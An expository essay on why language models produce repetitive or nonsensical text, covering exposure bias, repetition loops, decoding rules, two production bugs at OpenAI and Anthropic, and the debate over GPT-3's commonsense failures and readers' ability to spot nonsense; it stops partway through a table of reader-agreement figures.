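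During training, the model predicts each token from text that somebody else wrote. When it generates, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. According to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), the problem compounds because each error becomes part of the text the model predicts from, which moves its next probabilities away from those it would have given after correct text.

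Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a real web page, and measured how well the same model predicted them. The model predicted its own text from pure sampling less well (perplexity 22.7) than human text (12.4). They thought unlikely tokens had created contexts from which the model could hardly return to normal prose.

### Why the most probable text repeats itself

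Always choosing the most probable token avoids the tail but leads to repetition. The most probable sequence can be strange. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every toss, but a typical run includes about 40 tails. Similarly, people regularly write words that have fairly low probability under a model. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid stating the obvious.

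The table shows part of their results. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search with 16 partial texts | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.5 | 8.9% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.9 | 0.8% |
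| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.8 | 0.3% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% |
| Pure sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% |

Human writing had a much lower probability under the model than the output of beam search, so the repetition was not caused by too limited a search. A more thorough search for probable text would only have moved the output further from human writing. When beam search kept 64 or more partial texts at a time, it usually stopped straight after the prompt.

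Nucleus sampling came closest to human text in perplexity, but top-k with k set to 640 did nearly as well. On a measure that combined people's judgments with the model's probabilities, nucleus sampling scored 0.97, top-k 0.94 and pure sampling 0.67. The choice between the two rules therefore seems to matter less than how much of the tail of unlikely words they remove.

A loop also reinforces itself. Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase appeared, GPT-2 Large gave it a higher probability of appearing again. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tested, even those generated at random.

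In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) traced language models' repetitive output to their training text. They sorted each of five datasets by how repetitive its passages were, divided it into six parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

To test whether the training text was the cause, they hid some of the repeated phrases from the model's attention during training, so it had to predict words without looking back at earlier copies. With greedy decoding, the share of two-token sequences that were repeats fell from 47% to 10%, against 4% in human text. Hiding the same number of random tokens reduced the share only to 38%. But hiding repeated phrases also made the model worse at predicting real text, because some repetition is useful, as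 when an article about whales mentions whales again.

Larger models repeated themselves less, but the gains leveled off, and a model with 66 billion parameters was still highly repetitive. Instruction training on examples with little repetition reduced the share of repeats from 48% to 15% in Llama 2, an open model from Meta. When Li and colleagues used more repetitive examples from Wikipedia, the share rose to 54%. The choice of training examples may therefore partly explain why instruction-trained assistants repeat themselves less.

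Other researchers look for the cause inside the network. Transformers contain induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed them. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that covers this work, repetition can set in when these heads outweigh the others and the probability becomes concentrated on a few tokens. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' findings, since training on repetitive text can teach a network to rely on copying.

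However, the training text alone may not determine how often a model gets stuck repeating itself. Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared 17 finished models in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*. The test showed each model only two tokens at a time and always took the most probable next one. Pythia-160m ended up repeating a single token forever from 43% of the 96 random starting pairs. GPT-Neo-125m, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, did so from 5%.

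Two tokens is a very short context, and in four of six models the effect disappeared once they had 16 tokens of context. Vera Zúñiga adds that comparing finished models cannot refute Li and colleagues' experiment, which changed the training.

### Loops in reasoning models

Severe repetition returned with models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues gave open models problems from an American high-school mathematics contest and counted an answer as looping if it contained the same long string at least 20 times. At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, and one with 32 billion in 37%. On a problem about arranging letters into two-letter words, another small model kept restating that each word was a sorted pair.

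That small model had learned from the output of a larger one, which rarely looped. If it had learned perfectly, it would have looped just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues looked for the cause in what it had failed to learn. They considered n situations that are equally common in the training text. In each, the right step differs and has a probability of 1 − q, while an easy step, such as repeating a known fact, has a probability of q. If a model cannot tell the situations apart, its best prediction gives

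- the easy step a probability of q
- each of the n right steps a probability of (1 − q) / n.

With q = 0.3 and n = 5, the easy step gets a probability of 0.3 and each of the five others gets 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore takes the easy step every time, even though the right step was more than twice as common in training.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with a small transformer that had to navigate a network with five branches. The training examples sometimes went back to the start, which was the easy step. With greedy decoding, the model often went back and forth between the start and the fork. It reached the goal in 5% of cases, compared with 20% for choosing a branch at random. When they made one in every thousand training examples an endless loop, each return to the start made another more probable, until the model was almost certain to go back.

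They then changed the training examples to include some wrong branches, and the model did much better at higher temperatures. At temperature 1, it reached the goal 72% of the time, but it took 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. The randomness got the model out of loops but didn't help it learn which branch was right.

### Whether errors must accumulate

The calculation that gave 13% assumes that the risk is the same at every step and that one bad token makes the whole text a failure. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, discuss a well-known argument of this kind by the computer scientist Yann LeCun. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 100 tokens is entirely correct only 37% of the time, and the probability approaches zero as the text gets longer.

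They object that most tokens are easy to predict from the words nearby. By one measurement, only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend much on distant context. If k of a text's n tokens are of this kind, the probability that the whole text is correct is roughly

(1 − e₁)ᵏ × (1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e₁ is the error rate for those tokens and e₂ the much lower rate for the rest. With nine difficult tokens in 100, an error rate of 1% on them and almost none elsewhere, the text is correct 91% of the time.

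This slows the decline but does not necessarily stop it. If the share of difficult tokens stays at 9%, a 1,000-token text has 90 of them and is correct only 40% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that the number of difficult tokens grows more slowly than the text, and perhaps stops growing once the text's main facts are settled. They have not yet measured the number of difficult tokens and the two error rates on the same test.

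The error rate can also rise as a text gets longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

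Sinha and colleagues then planted errors in the record of earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. Earlier mistakes did not affect models that reasoned before each answer. *LongProc* (2025), a test of long structured outputs, also found that errors usually became more frequent with length, beyond what a constant error rate would produce. The experiment with planted errors shows directly that a model's earlier mistakes can cause later ones, though those mistakes were wrong sums rather than gibberish.

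Some mistakes do no lasting damage. A writer who chooses a bad word can correct it in the next sentence or carry on, whereas an error in a running total makes every later total wrong.

### Two failures in the software

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users gibberish answers. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) quotes one in which ChatGPT asked whether it would "glad your clickies to grasp-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type". The reply still has the form of a polite question, but many of its words are absurd.

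OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the failure to an update meant to improve the user experience. The program handles each token as a number, and the bug made it choose slightly wrong numbers, which produced words that made no sense. This happened because the inference kernels, small programs that do the model's arithmetic on graphics chips, gave incorrect results on certain arrangements of chips. The report does not specify whether the kernels miscalculated the tokens' scores or made an error in selecting a token from those scores. About seven and a half hours after it began investigating, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT was working normally.

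In August and September 2025, three bugs affected Anthropic's Claude models. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), one sent requests to the wrong servers and the other two interfered with the choice of tokens.

The first of these began on August 25, when Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on servers that used Google's TPU chips. An optimization meant to speed up the model then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely have appeared. Some users who wrote in English saw a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some computer code contained obvious syntax errors. The probabilities were already wrong before the program drew a token. Claude uses nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999 to avoid nonsense, but this removes only the least likely tokens, so it cannot remove a bad token that has wrongly been given a high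 probability.

The other bug could remove the most probable token. Claude runs on many chips at once, and Anthropic used an approximate version of top-k to find the most probable tokens quickly. With certain configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, the approximation gave completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024, for a different bug that also dropped the top token, had been hiding this fault. In late August, engineers fixed what they took to be the underlying cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the faulty approximation. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly two other models.

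The harm from losing the top token depends on what else is on the list. If "boil" disappears after "The kettle began to", the program can still choose "whistle", but if "Paris" disappears after "The Eiffel Tower is in", there may be no good choice left. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, which made the bug hard to find. Anthropic's routine tests didn't detect the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

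### Why better decoding cannot supply knowledge

Both companies restored normal answers by repairing the software that ran the models. What the models had learned about words did not change during the failures. Word salad alone is therefore not evidence that a model lacks knowledge of meaning, which fits Dou and colleagues' comparison of decoding rules for GPT-3.

No decoding rule can add knowledge that the model's probabilities do not contain. Temperature leaves the tokens ranked in the same order, and top-k and nucleus sampling only remove the least likely ones. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 0.3. Greedy decoding will be wrong every time, while pure sampling will be right three times in ten. A repetition penalty can change the order, but it is based on which tokens have already appeared, not on what they mean.

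Sampling several answers from a language model and taking the most common one can sometimes improve accuracy. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment in which this raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points without further training. The method works when the model makes different mistakes but often arrives at the same correct answer. When the model lacks a fact, it tends to repeat the same error, and choosing the most common answer does not help.

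Nucleus sampling had a similar limit in Holtzman and colleagues' study. In one example, GPT-2 Large continued a news report about whales stranded on the Australian coast. The passage was fluent and did not repeat itself, but it moved from whale calves to petrels and then to "a few new fowl". The model seems to have confused whales with birds. Nucleus sampling had already excluded the least likely tokens, so the birds came from the more likely ones that remained.

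## What GPT-3 wrote, and what its failures showed

GPT-2 wrote about dogs as strangely as it wrote about whales. When one user tried to make it state how many legs a dog has, it wrote that a dog has as many as a man but fewer than a gorilla, and that its brains "are divided equally between the two front legs". The user suggested that people rarely write that a dog has four legs because they learn it by looking at one. The text a model learns from might therefore contain little direct evidence of the fact.

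Gary Marcus published a collection of such failures in January 2020, and the blogger Scott Alexander reprinted most of them in *My Bet* (2022). Marcus typed the beginning of a sentence and let GPT-2 finish it. When the prompt described four plates with one cookie on each, GPT-2 gave the total as 24. When a water bottle broke and all the water came out, GPT-2 wrote that "roughly 6-8 drops of beer" remained. It also wrote that someone who grew up in Mykonos spoke fluent Creole, although it completed the same sentence correctly for Athens.

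Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of an idea he credited to the philosopher John Locke, that a mind can start as a blank slate and learn everything from experience. GPT-2 was trained with huge amounts of text and computing power and had almost nothing built in. Its knowledge was still "superficial and unreliable", so Marcus concluded that researchers should invest in different approaches.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had already complained in 2019 that Marcus was overlooking a discovery about language. In 2001 Marcus had surveyed 21 neural networks built to model one small part of English, the past tense. The networks tended to produce blends such as "ated", whereas a child who has not mastered "ate" says "eated", applying the regular rule to an exception. Less than twenty years later, GPT-2 could handle irregular verbs, agreement and long sentences with many clauses together, and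 could imitate Vladimir Nabokov's prose after further training on his books. As nostalgebraist agreed, it did this without common sense or any idea that words refer to things.

Marcus had objected that such networks have no direct way to handle compositionality, by which a phrase gets its meaning from its parts and their arrangement. Nostalgebraist replied that GPT-2 writes well, so either it has compositionality in some form that is hard to see from its design, or good writing doesn't require compositionality, which few linguists would have predicted.

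The user who had asked about the dog's legs replied that GPT-2's kind of writing mostly doesn't need compositionality, since GPT-2 gets grammar and style right but has no concept of whether its sentences are true. Nostalgebraist granted that if compositionality is defined by what phrases mean, nobody should expect it from a program that handles only words. But Marcus's older argument had covered grammar as well as meaning, because both require phrases nested inside phrases. The dilemma is convincing about grammar, but it doesn't help with the cookies, and nostalgebraist did not claim that it did. GPT-2 could write pages of grammatical text without sense in a recognizable style, something Chomsky had needed to invent a sentence to demonstrate.

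### The 157 runs

GPT-3 has about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and Marcus and Ernest Davis wanted to know whether the larger size had fixed these faults. OpenAI had not given them access, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran their prompts in August 2020. Marcus and Davis published all 157 runs in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*.

*Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) describes about 80 different prompts, most of which were the opening of a small everyday story that GPT-3 then continued. Summers-Stay ran nearly all of them twice, once at temperature 0 and once at his preferred settings (temperature 0.7, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, and a penalty for repeating tokens). Marcus and Davis judged 71 continuations reasonable, 70 clearly unreasonable, and 16 flawed, meaning nearly right or barely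 possible.

These figures do not mean that GPT-3 had common sense 45% of the time, because Marcus and Davis wrote the prompts to be difficult. They also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded every prompt that the game continued sensibly. They kept no record of the discarded prompts, so the 80 that remained might have come from 100 or from 1,000. Some of the 80 are near-duplicates that they reran after correcting a typing error. Marcus and Davis call the totals "essentially meaningless" and ask other researchers not to use the list as a benchmark.

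The list is more useful for comparing decoding settings. In its first 45 runs, which are listed under biological and physical reasoning, Marcus and Davis counted 14 successes in 23 runs at temperature 0 and 2 in 22 at Summers-Stay's settings. Part of the gap comes from their scoring, since they did not penalize GPT-3 for repeating the prompt at temperature 0. But the two settings often gave different answers to the same question. In one prompt, "you" were born while your mother was in Barcelona and your father was in Tokyo. GPT-3 put the birth in Barcelona at temperature 0 and in Tokyo at Summers-Stay's settings.

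The Barcelona answer also shows that a judgment of success can be lenient. Marcus and Davis marked the run a success even though GPT-3 went on to write that you had never been to Barcelona, which contradicts its previous sentence.

### Grape juice, a bathing suit and a cremation company

Marcus and Davis picked six passages for their article in MIT Technology Review that became the best-known examples of GPT-3's nonsense. In the prompt for one, you pour yourself some cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, but you have a cold and can't smell anything, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

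Their explanation was that this sentence, or something like it, often follows the words about being thirsty and drinking. An intelligent reader would instead work out whether the mixture is dangerous. Other runs on the list support the idea that GPT-3 was following the pattern of a story. When bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant replaced the grape juice, the temperature-0 continuation put you in the hospital. You died only in the grape juice version, although grape juice was the only harmless ingredient of the four. In the full record of one such run, GPT-3 added a moral about drinks: "make sure you know what it is."

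Nearly every detail in the prompt fits a story about poison. The blocked nose would hardly be worth mentioning if the drink were safe, so a person asked to finish the story might also expect something bad to happen. But that person would probably notice that grape juice can't kill anyone, and perhaps explain the harm with an allergy or turn the story into a joke. GPT-3 continued the poison story without accounting for the fact that grape juice isn't deadly.

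In the bathing suit passage, which has a similar setup, you are a defense lawyer due in court. Your suit pants are stained, but your bathing suit is clean, stylish and expensive. GPT-3 had you decide to wear the bathing suit. Marcus and Davis thought that the phrase about the clean bathing suit had led GPT-3 to treat it as an alternative to a suit. This choice is weaker evidence of misunderstanding than it seems, because the prompt reads like the start of a comic story. The next sentence is stranger, because a bailiff meets you at the courthouse and escorts you to the courtroom as if lawyers dressed like this every day. A comic writer would have shown the bailiff reacting, since the joke depends on everyone knowing what people wear in court.

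The lemonade passage fails in a different way. The narrator stirs a glass of lemonade with a cigarette, which turns out to be a bad idea because, GPT-3 continued, "it kept falling on the floor". Then an unidentified man decides to found the Cremation Association of North America, "a major cremation provider with 145 locations". Marcus and Davis called this irrelevant nonsense, which is accurate for the passage as printed in the magazine.

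Their full record shows that GPT-3 put a closing quotation mark after "floor" and began a new paragraph, which the magazine version leaves out. The mark turns everything before it into something a man said, and "he" is that man. The text has changed from a party anecdote into a magazine profile of a company founder. GPT-3 probably produced the quotation mark through an unlucky random draw, and then had to continue from it. This explains the pronoun and the business jargon, but not what cremation has to do with lemonade.

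Summers-Stay's settings produced that passage. At temperature 0, GPT-3 instead wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass and a straw broke in the attempt to fish it out, and Marcus and Davis accepted this version as a success. But temperature 0 did not always give better results. In another of the published passages, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. GPT-3's solution at temperature 0 was to saw off the top half of the door, while its solution with more randomness was to take the table apart.

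Marcus and Davis concluded from all this that GPT-3's grammar was perfect but that it had "only the dimmest sense" of what words mean, and no sense at all of how words relate to the world. In their view, it learned how people use words together and then performed "a massive act of cutting and pasting". Summers-Stay compared GPT-3 to an improvising actor who has only read about the world in books and will fake whatever he doesn't know.

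The passages are good evidence that GPT-3 was unreliable, but weaker evidence for the claim that it learned only correlations between words. On the same list, GPT-3 wrote that a pen melted in hot coffee, and when a sparrow had nested on a sack of flour, it wrote that you wait for the eggs to hatch. Cutting and pasting could perhaps produce those continuations too, but then it is hard to say which continuation would have counted against the claim.

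### Questions with no sensible answer

A month before the article appeared, the software engineer Kevin Lacker had found another weakness, which he described in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020). In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Lacker found that GPT-3 could answer ordinary questions about dogs and presidents well enough to pass for a person, so he asked questions nobody would normally ask. GPT-3 replied that a foot has two eyes, that the sun has one, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When asked which colorless green ideas sleep furiously, it answered that they are "the ideas of a sleep furiously". When Lacker then asked whether it understood these questions, it replied that it did.

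Some of the wrong answers were quite well informed. Asked who was president of the United States in 1620, long before the country existed, GPT-3 named James I, who was then king of England and ruled its American colonies. It named a ruler from the right period but did not reject the question.

In 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 nonsensical questions. Hofstadter reported in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* that GPT-3 gave 18 hours and 33 minutes as the world record for walking across the English Channel, and supplied a date when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. He saw a "mind-boggling hollowness" beneath the plausible prose of such answers. A later benchmark, BullshitBench, tests models on nonsensical questions more systematically.

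Lacker himself pointed out a problem with this evidence. Before each conversation he gave GPT-3 five sample questions with correct answers, as OpenAI recommended, and all five questions were sensible. After five confident answers, a base model will most probably answer a sixth question confidently too, even if the question is absurd.

Two philosophers described the same property in *Philosophers On GPT-3* (Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, 2020). Amanda Askell, who worked at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-3 will continue as whichever character the prompt introduces, whether that is Sarah, who likes science, or Bob, who thinks it is nonsense. David Chalmers compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents and seems to have no goals of its own beyond completing text. On this view, the answers Lacker got came from a character who always has an answer. Those answers don't show whether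 GPT-3 could also write a character who objects to the questions.

GPT-3 could identify nonsense when prompted to do so. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI added two examples of nonsense to Lacker's prompt, along with an introduction describing an AI that answers normal questions but responds to nonsense with "yo be real". *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* tested this approach on more questions, using six nonsensical examples among the sensible ones in the prompt. GPT-3 objected to 14 of 15 nonsensical questions, including how much red weighs and how many kidneys a pencil has. It treated 29 of 36 sensible questions as sensible.

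For the question of how many bonks are in a quoit, the test also recorded the model's probabilities. With Cammarata's prompt, the first token of the objection "yo be real" had a probability of 36%. The next most likely token, at 17.5%, was "A", which led to the answer that a quoit has two bonks. At temperature 0 the model always gives the objection, but with random sampling it would sometimes have made up a number.

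GPT-3 had partly picked up the wrong pattern from the examples. At first it labeled the question of how a hard drive works nonsense, apparently because both examples beginning with "How" were nonsensical. Adding two sensible "How" questions to the examples fixed this, and the total of 29 includes the corrected answer. The test also had eight sensible questions, not included in the totals, that resembled the nonsensical examples. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including why Hawaii has so many rainbows.

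Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, not sense from nonsense. He tested this with a prompt that allowed three responses: an answer, "I don't know" for meaningful questions, and "yo be real" for nonsense. GPT-3 responded "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand, though both questions are odd but meaningful. It responded "I don't know" when asked whether someone can put a tomato on a driver's license. Davis judged that GPT-3 sorted the questions better than chance but not reliably, and noted that his sample was very small.

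He later told GPT-3 to answer logically and point out any nonsensical question. GPT-3 then rejected a request for advice on growing delphiniums as illogical, on the grounds that the person asking was having trouble growing them (Davis, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, 2022).

The same method worked on Hofstadter's questions. National Academies slides based on a 2023 paper by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski include a prompt for a question-answering bot that replies "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions. Given this prompt, GPT-3 replied "Nonsense" to the questions about the English Channel and the Golden Gate Bridge. Hofstadter's original exchanges therefore did not show that GPT-3 could not tell these questions from normal ones. But Davis's results make it doubtful that GPT-3 was distinguishing sense from nonsense. A walk across the English Channel is both absurd and unusual, so a test needs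 questions that are only one or the other.

### Whether rewording the prompt is fair

Marcus and Davis expected the same defense of the juice passage and tested it. They told GPT-3 that some mixtures in the questions that followed had serious consequences and others were fine. Then they repeated the story and offered a choice between a dangerous mixture and a safe one. GPT-3 correctly chose the safe one.

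They wrote that an optimist would take this as proof that GPT-3 had the knowledge all along and that the wording had confused it. They objected that you have "no way of knowing in advance" which wording will work. Someone who doesn't already know whether grape juice is safe can't tell which prompt gave the right answer. Their success with the juice question is also weak evidence for the optimist's view, because there were only two options and guessing would be right half the time.

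Alexander's experiments with a later GPT-3 illustrate the difficulty. In one of Marcus's old prompts, a narrator leaves some keys in a pub and goes home, and the prompt ends "My keys are now". The later model put the keys in the narrator's purse. Alexander thought this reasonable, since people who say "now" usually mean that something has changed. He rewrote the prompt so that someone leaves keys on a table in a bar, and GPT-3 answered that they would be gone by the next morning. On his third attempt, in question-and-answer form, it said that the keys were on the table in the bar. Alexander knew which answer he was looking for, and he would have had a different result if he had stopped at the second version.

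In other cases the rewording removes a real ambiguity. Marcus had counted it as an error when GPT-2 completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", and GPT-3 did the same. Alexander replied that Americans do not normally tell each other that they speak fluent English, so someone who mentions being fluent probably means another language. When he asked GPT-3 for the likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, it answered English. "Spanish" was a good prediction of what people write, which is what the model learned to produce.

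*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* points out that in tests of this kind, one good answer can show that a model is able to do something, but a bad answer can't show that it is unable to, because another prompt might work. Taken alone, this would make any claim about what GPT-3 knows impossible to refute. Askell drew a more useful distinction between a model that can't do a task and one that could do it but hasn't grasped the task from the prompt. Researchers can tell the two apart by fixing the prompt's wording in advance and trying it on many new questions, including some where the tempting answer is wrong. Davis's three-way test was a small experiment of this kind.

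Marcus and Davis were right that GPT-3 was unreliable. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) gave it standard psychology experiments and found that it did about as well as people, or better, on problems presented as short stories. But small changes to those stories could lead it "vastly astray". A person who knows that grape juice is harmless will usually say so however the question is phrased. That consistency is part of what people normally mean by knowing something, and GPT-3 lacked it.

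### The same prompts on later models

The economist Gary Smith noticed in March 2022 that GPT-3 had suddenly improved. In January, he had asked it four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. Two of the answers were yes, and another was "That depends. Do you have a TV?" In March, the answer was sensible advice against doing so. Its ending for the lemonade story had also changed, and the cigarette now made the drink taste worse.

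Smith had read that OpenAI employed about 40 contractors, and he suspected that they were correcting bad answers by hand. He was especially suspicious of a change in one answer. When he asked on March 18 whether he should use random numbers to grade his students, GPT-3's response was that there was no definitive answer. The next day, the response was a firm no.

A spokesperson told the reporter Katyanna Quach that OpenAI "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Another user reran Smith's questions and found that an older version of the model gave answers like those of March 18 and a newer version gave answers like those of March 19. Smith had probably switched versions without noticing, and he accepted that he had been mistaken about the contractors. OpenAI had used the contractors' work to train InstructGPT, and such training can improve answers to questions no contractor has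 seen.

That June, Alexander put Marcus's prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. He also tried a similar example of each, to check that OpenAI had not just added the published ones to the training data. The newer model got between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he counted. He gave it four and a half out of six on the prompts from MIT Technology Review. In its completions, the table's legs were removed instead of the door being sawn in half, and the clothes were at the dry cleaner's. The lawyer still chose the bathing suit, but the completion added that it "would not be appropriate court attire" and suggested an apology, so Alexander gave that answer half a point.

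He saw a pattern in which a critic finds that a model fails at something trivial and takes this as proof that the task requires real intelligence. A year or two later, a larger model of the same kind can do it, and the critic finds a harder task. Alexander claimed that none of these failures was good evidence for Marcus's view of intelligence, but he did not claim to have proved that view wrong.

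In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus agreed that right answers had become more likely, but replied that fixing examples did not fix the problem, which was that the models had no internal model of the world. His test was whether he and Davis could still easily find new failures of the same kinds, and they could. Davis asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and told it to think step by step. It wrote that someone must bury the cow and that a new one takes nine months to be born, so the cow would be alive again in nine months at the earliest.

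The cow question presupposes that the cow will live again, much as Hofstadter's question presupposed that somebody had moved the bridge. When Davis asked instead whether the cow would ever be alive again, GPT-3 answered no. Asked how much milk a dead cow would produce in the next week, it answered that the logical solution was none and the mathematical solution was 49 gallons. Davis says these examples are somewhat cherry-picked but represent most of his experiments.

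Davis also found a flaw in Alexander's method. Alexander had tested only prompts that the earlier models failed, so he could see improvements but not new mistakes. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 prompts correctly. It will fail about 50 on the first run, and if someone retests only those 50, it will get about 25 right without having improved. When Davis reran the whole list from 2020, he found fewer absurd answers and some new successes, but also failures on some prompts that had succeeded before. The overall gain was much smaller than Alexander's results suggested.

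Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed, but he disagreed with Marcus about what the failures would mean. He had put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He argued that nobody thinks a five-year-old lacks some special faculty for modeling the world; children do what adults do, only less well, and the same might be true of GPT-3.

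The comparison uses only one child and total scores, and two systems can get the same total by making different mistakes. But since the child made errors too, it does show that silly errors alone don't prove a system lacks a mental faculty. Alexander thought the odds that scale alone would be enough were close to even. He gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems, performing perhaps better than a ten-year-old.

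GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that it answered all 15 of the prompts in Alexander's article correctly. The prompts were famous by then, and Marcus had warned against testing a model on well-known examples word for word. Some readers suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on them. One reader altered a couple of the prompts and got equally good results. Another pointed out that the published articles contain GPT-3's wrong continuations, so a model that only pasted together what it had read should have repeated the mistakes. Training on the prompts would explain the correct answers only if OpenAI had added those answers or GPT-4 had learned from the criticism, which would take more than cutting and pasting.

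Readers soon found other mistakes, such as GPT-4 giving the wrong word when asked for the third word of a sentence. This kind of error may come from the way models process text as tokens, and has little to do with knowing what grape juice is. A comment on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* notes that the models behind ChatGPT apparently answered Hofstadter's questions correctly, but still frequently made things up. By then, Hofstadter had publicly begun to revise the skeptical view that his questions to GPT-3 had helped to spread. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI* describes a podcast interview, posted in June 2023, in which he did so.

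## How well people and AI judges notice nonsense

Marcus, Davis and Hofstadter were looking for nonsense, and they knew what a sensible answer would look like because they wrote most of the prompts themselves. Ordinary readers have neither advantage. When Brown and colleagues asked people whether a person or a program had written a short news article, they were right about GPT-3's articles roughly 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), by Elizabeth Clark and her colleagues, similarly found that untrained readers did no better than chance with GPT-3's writing.

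Telling whether a person or a model wrote a text is a different task from noticing nonsense, though. A reader may see that a paragraph is muddled and still think a tired journalist wrote it.

### What ten readers found

Dou and colleagues thought that ordinary readers could criticize machine text well if they had to point to what was wrong with it. Their crowd workers first took a paid training course and had to score at least 90 out of 100 on a test. They then read the first sentence of a real news article and a paragraph that followed it, without knowing whether the paragraph came from the article or from a model. For each fault, they marked the shortest stretch of text that contained it, chose one of ten error types, rated how serious it was and explained the problem. Ten workers read each of the 1,300 paragraphs, and they marked about three faults per reading. The articles dated from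 January 2020, after GPT-3's training data ended and before the pandemic dominated the news.

According to one of the opening sentences, the long-rumored Apple car might finally become a reality. GPT-3 continued with a reference to the Financial Times and a list of Apple's recent moves: hiring 1,200 engineers for its phone software, building a testing track for CarPlay, developing a Lincoln Navigator and poaching Burberry's head of product design. The passage ended with "We know what you're thinking: Another Monday?" CarPlay is software that puts a phone's apps on a dashboard, so it has little need for a testing track, and the Lincoln Navigator is another company's car.

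Someone who skims this text will recognize the names and the rhythm of technology news, and nearly every item relates to Apple or cars. Readers notice the nonsense only when they ask what an item would mean if it were true. That takes time, and people reading the news seldom have a reason to do it.

The study compared the human originals with text from four models, all run with the same decoding settings. Three were GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 XL and GPT-3, from smallest to largest. The fourth, Grover, has the same design and size as GPT-2 XL but was trained on news articles. For each type of error, Dou and colleagues calculated the average share of a paragraph that readers had marked.

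Incoherence, factual errors and violations of common sense all took up less of the text as models grew. Grover's training on news also reduced them, and human writing had the least of all three. Grammatical errors, departures from the prompt and arithmetic errors leveled off. GPT-3 did no better on them than models with less than a hundredth of its parameters, although people still made fewer grammatical errors and kept closer to the prompt. The grammar result fits the evidence that models learn grammar early and then have little left to gain.

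These results describe base models from 2019 and 2020, so they don't show how often the assistants of 2026 make errors. The study's findings about readers are less dated.

Dou and colleagues had ten workers mark each paragraph because, in pilot rounds, each worker had found only some of the errors. To measure this, they later compared each worker's marks with the combined marks of the other nine. The table's second column gives the share of one worker's marked words that the others had also marked for the same fault. The third gives the share of the others' marked words that the one worker found.

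| Type of error | One reader's marks that the others shared | The others' marks that one reader found |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 88% | 35% |
| Departure from the prompt | 88% | 31% |
| Incoherence | 69% | 15% |
| Arithmetic | 72% | 14% |
| Self-contradiction | 51% | 9% |
| Grammar and usage | 30% | 4% |
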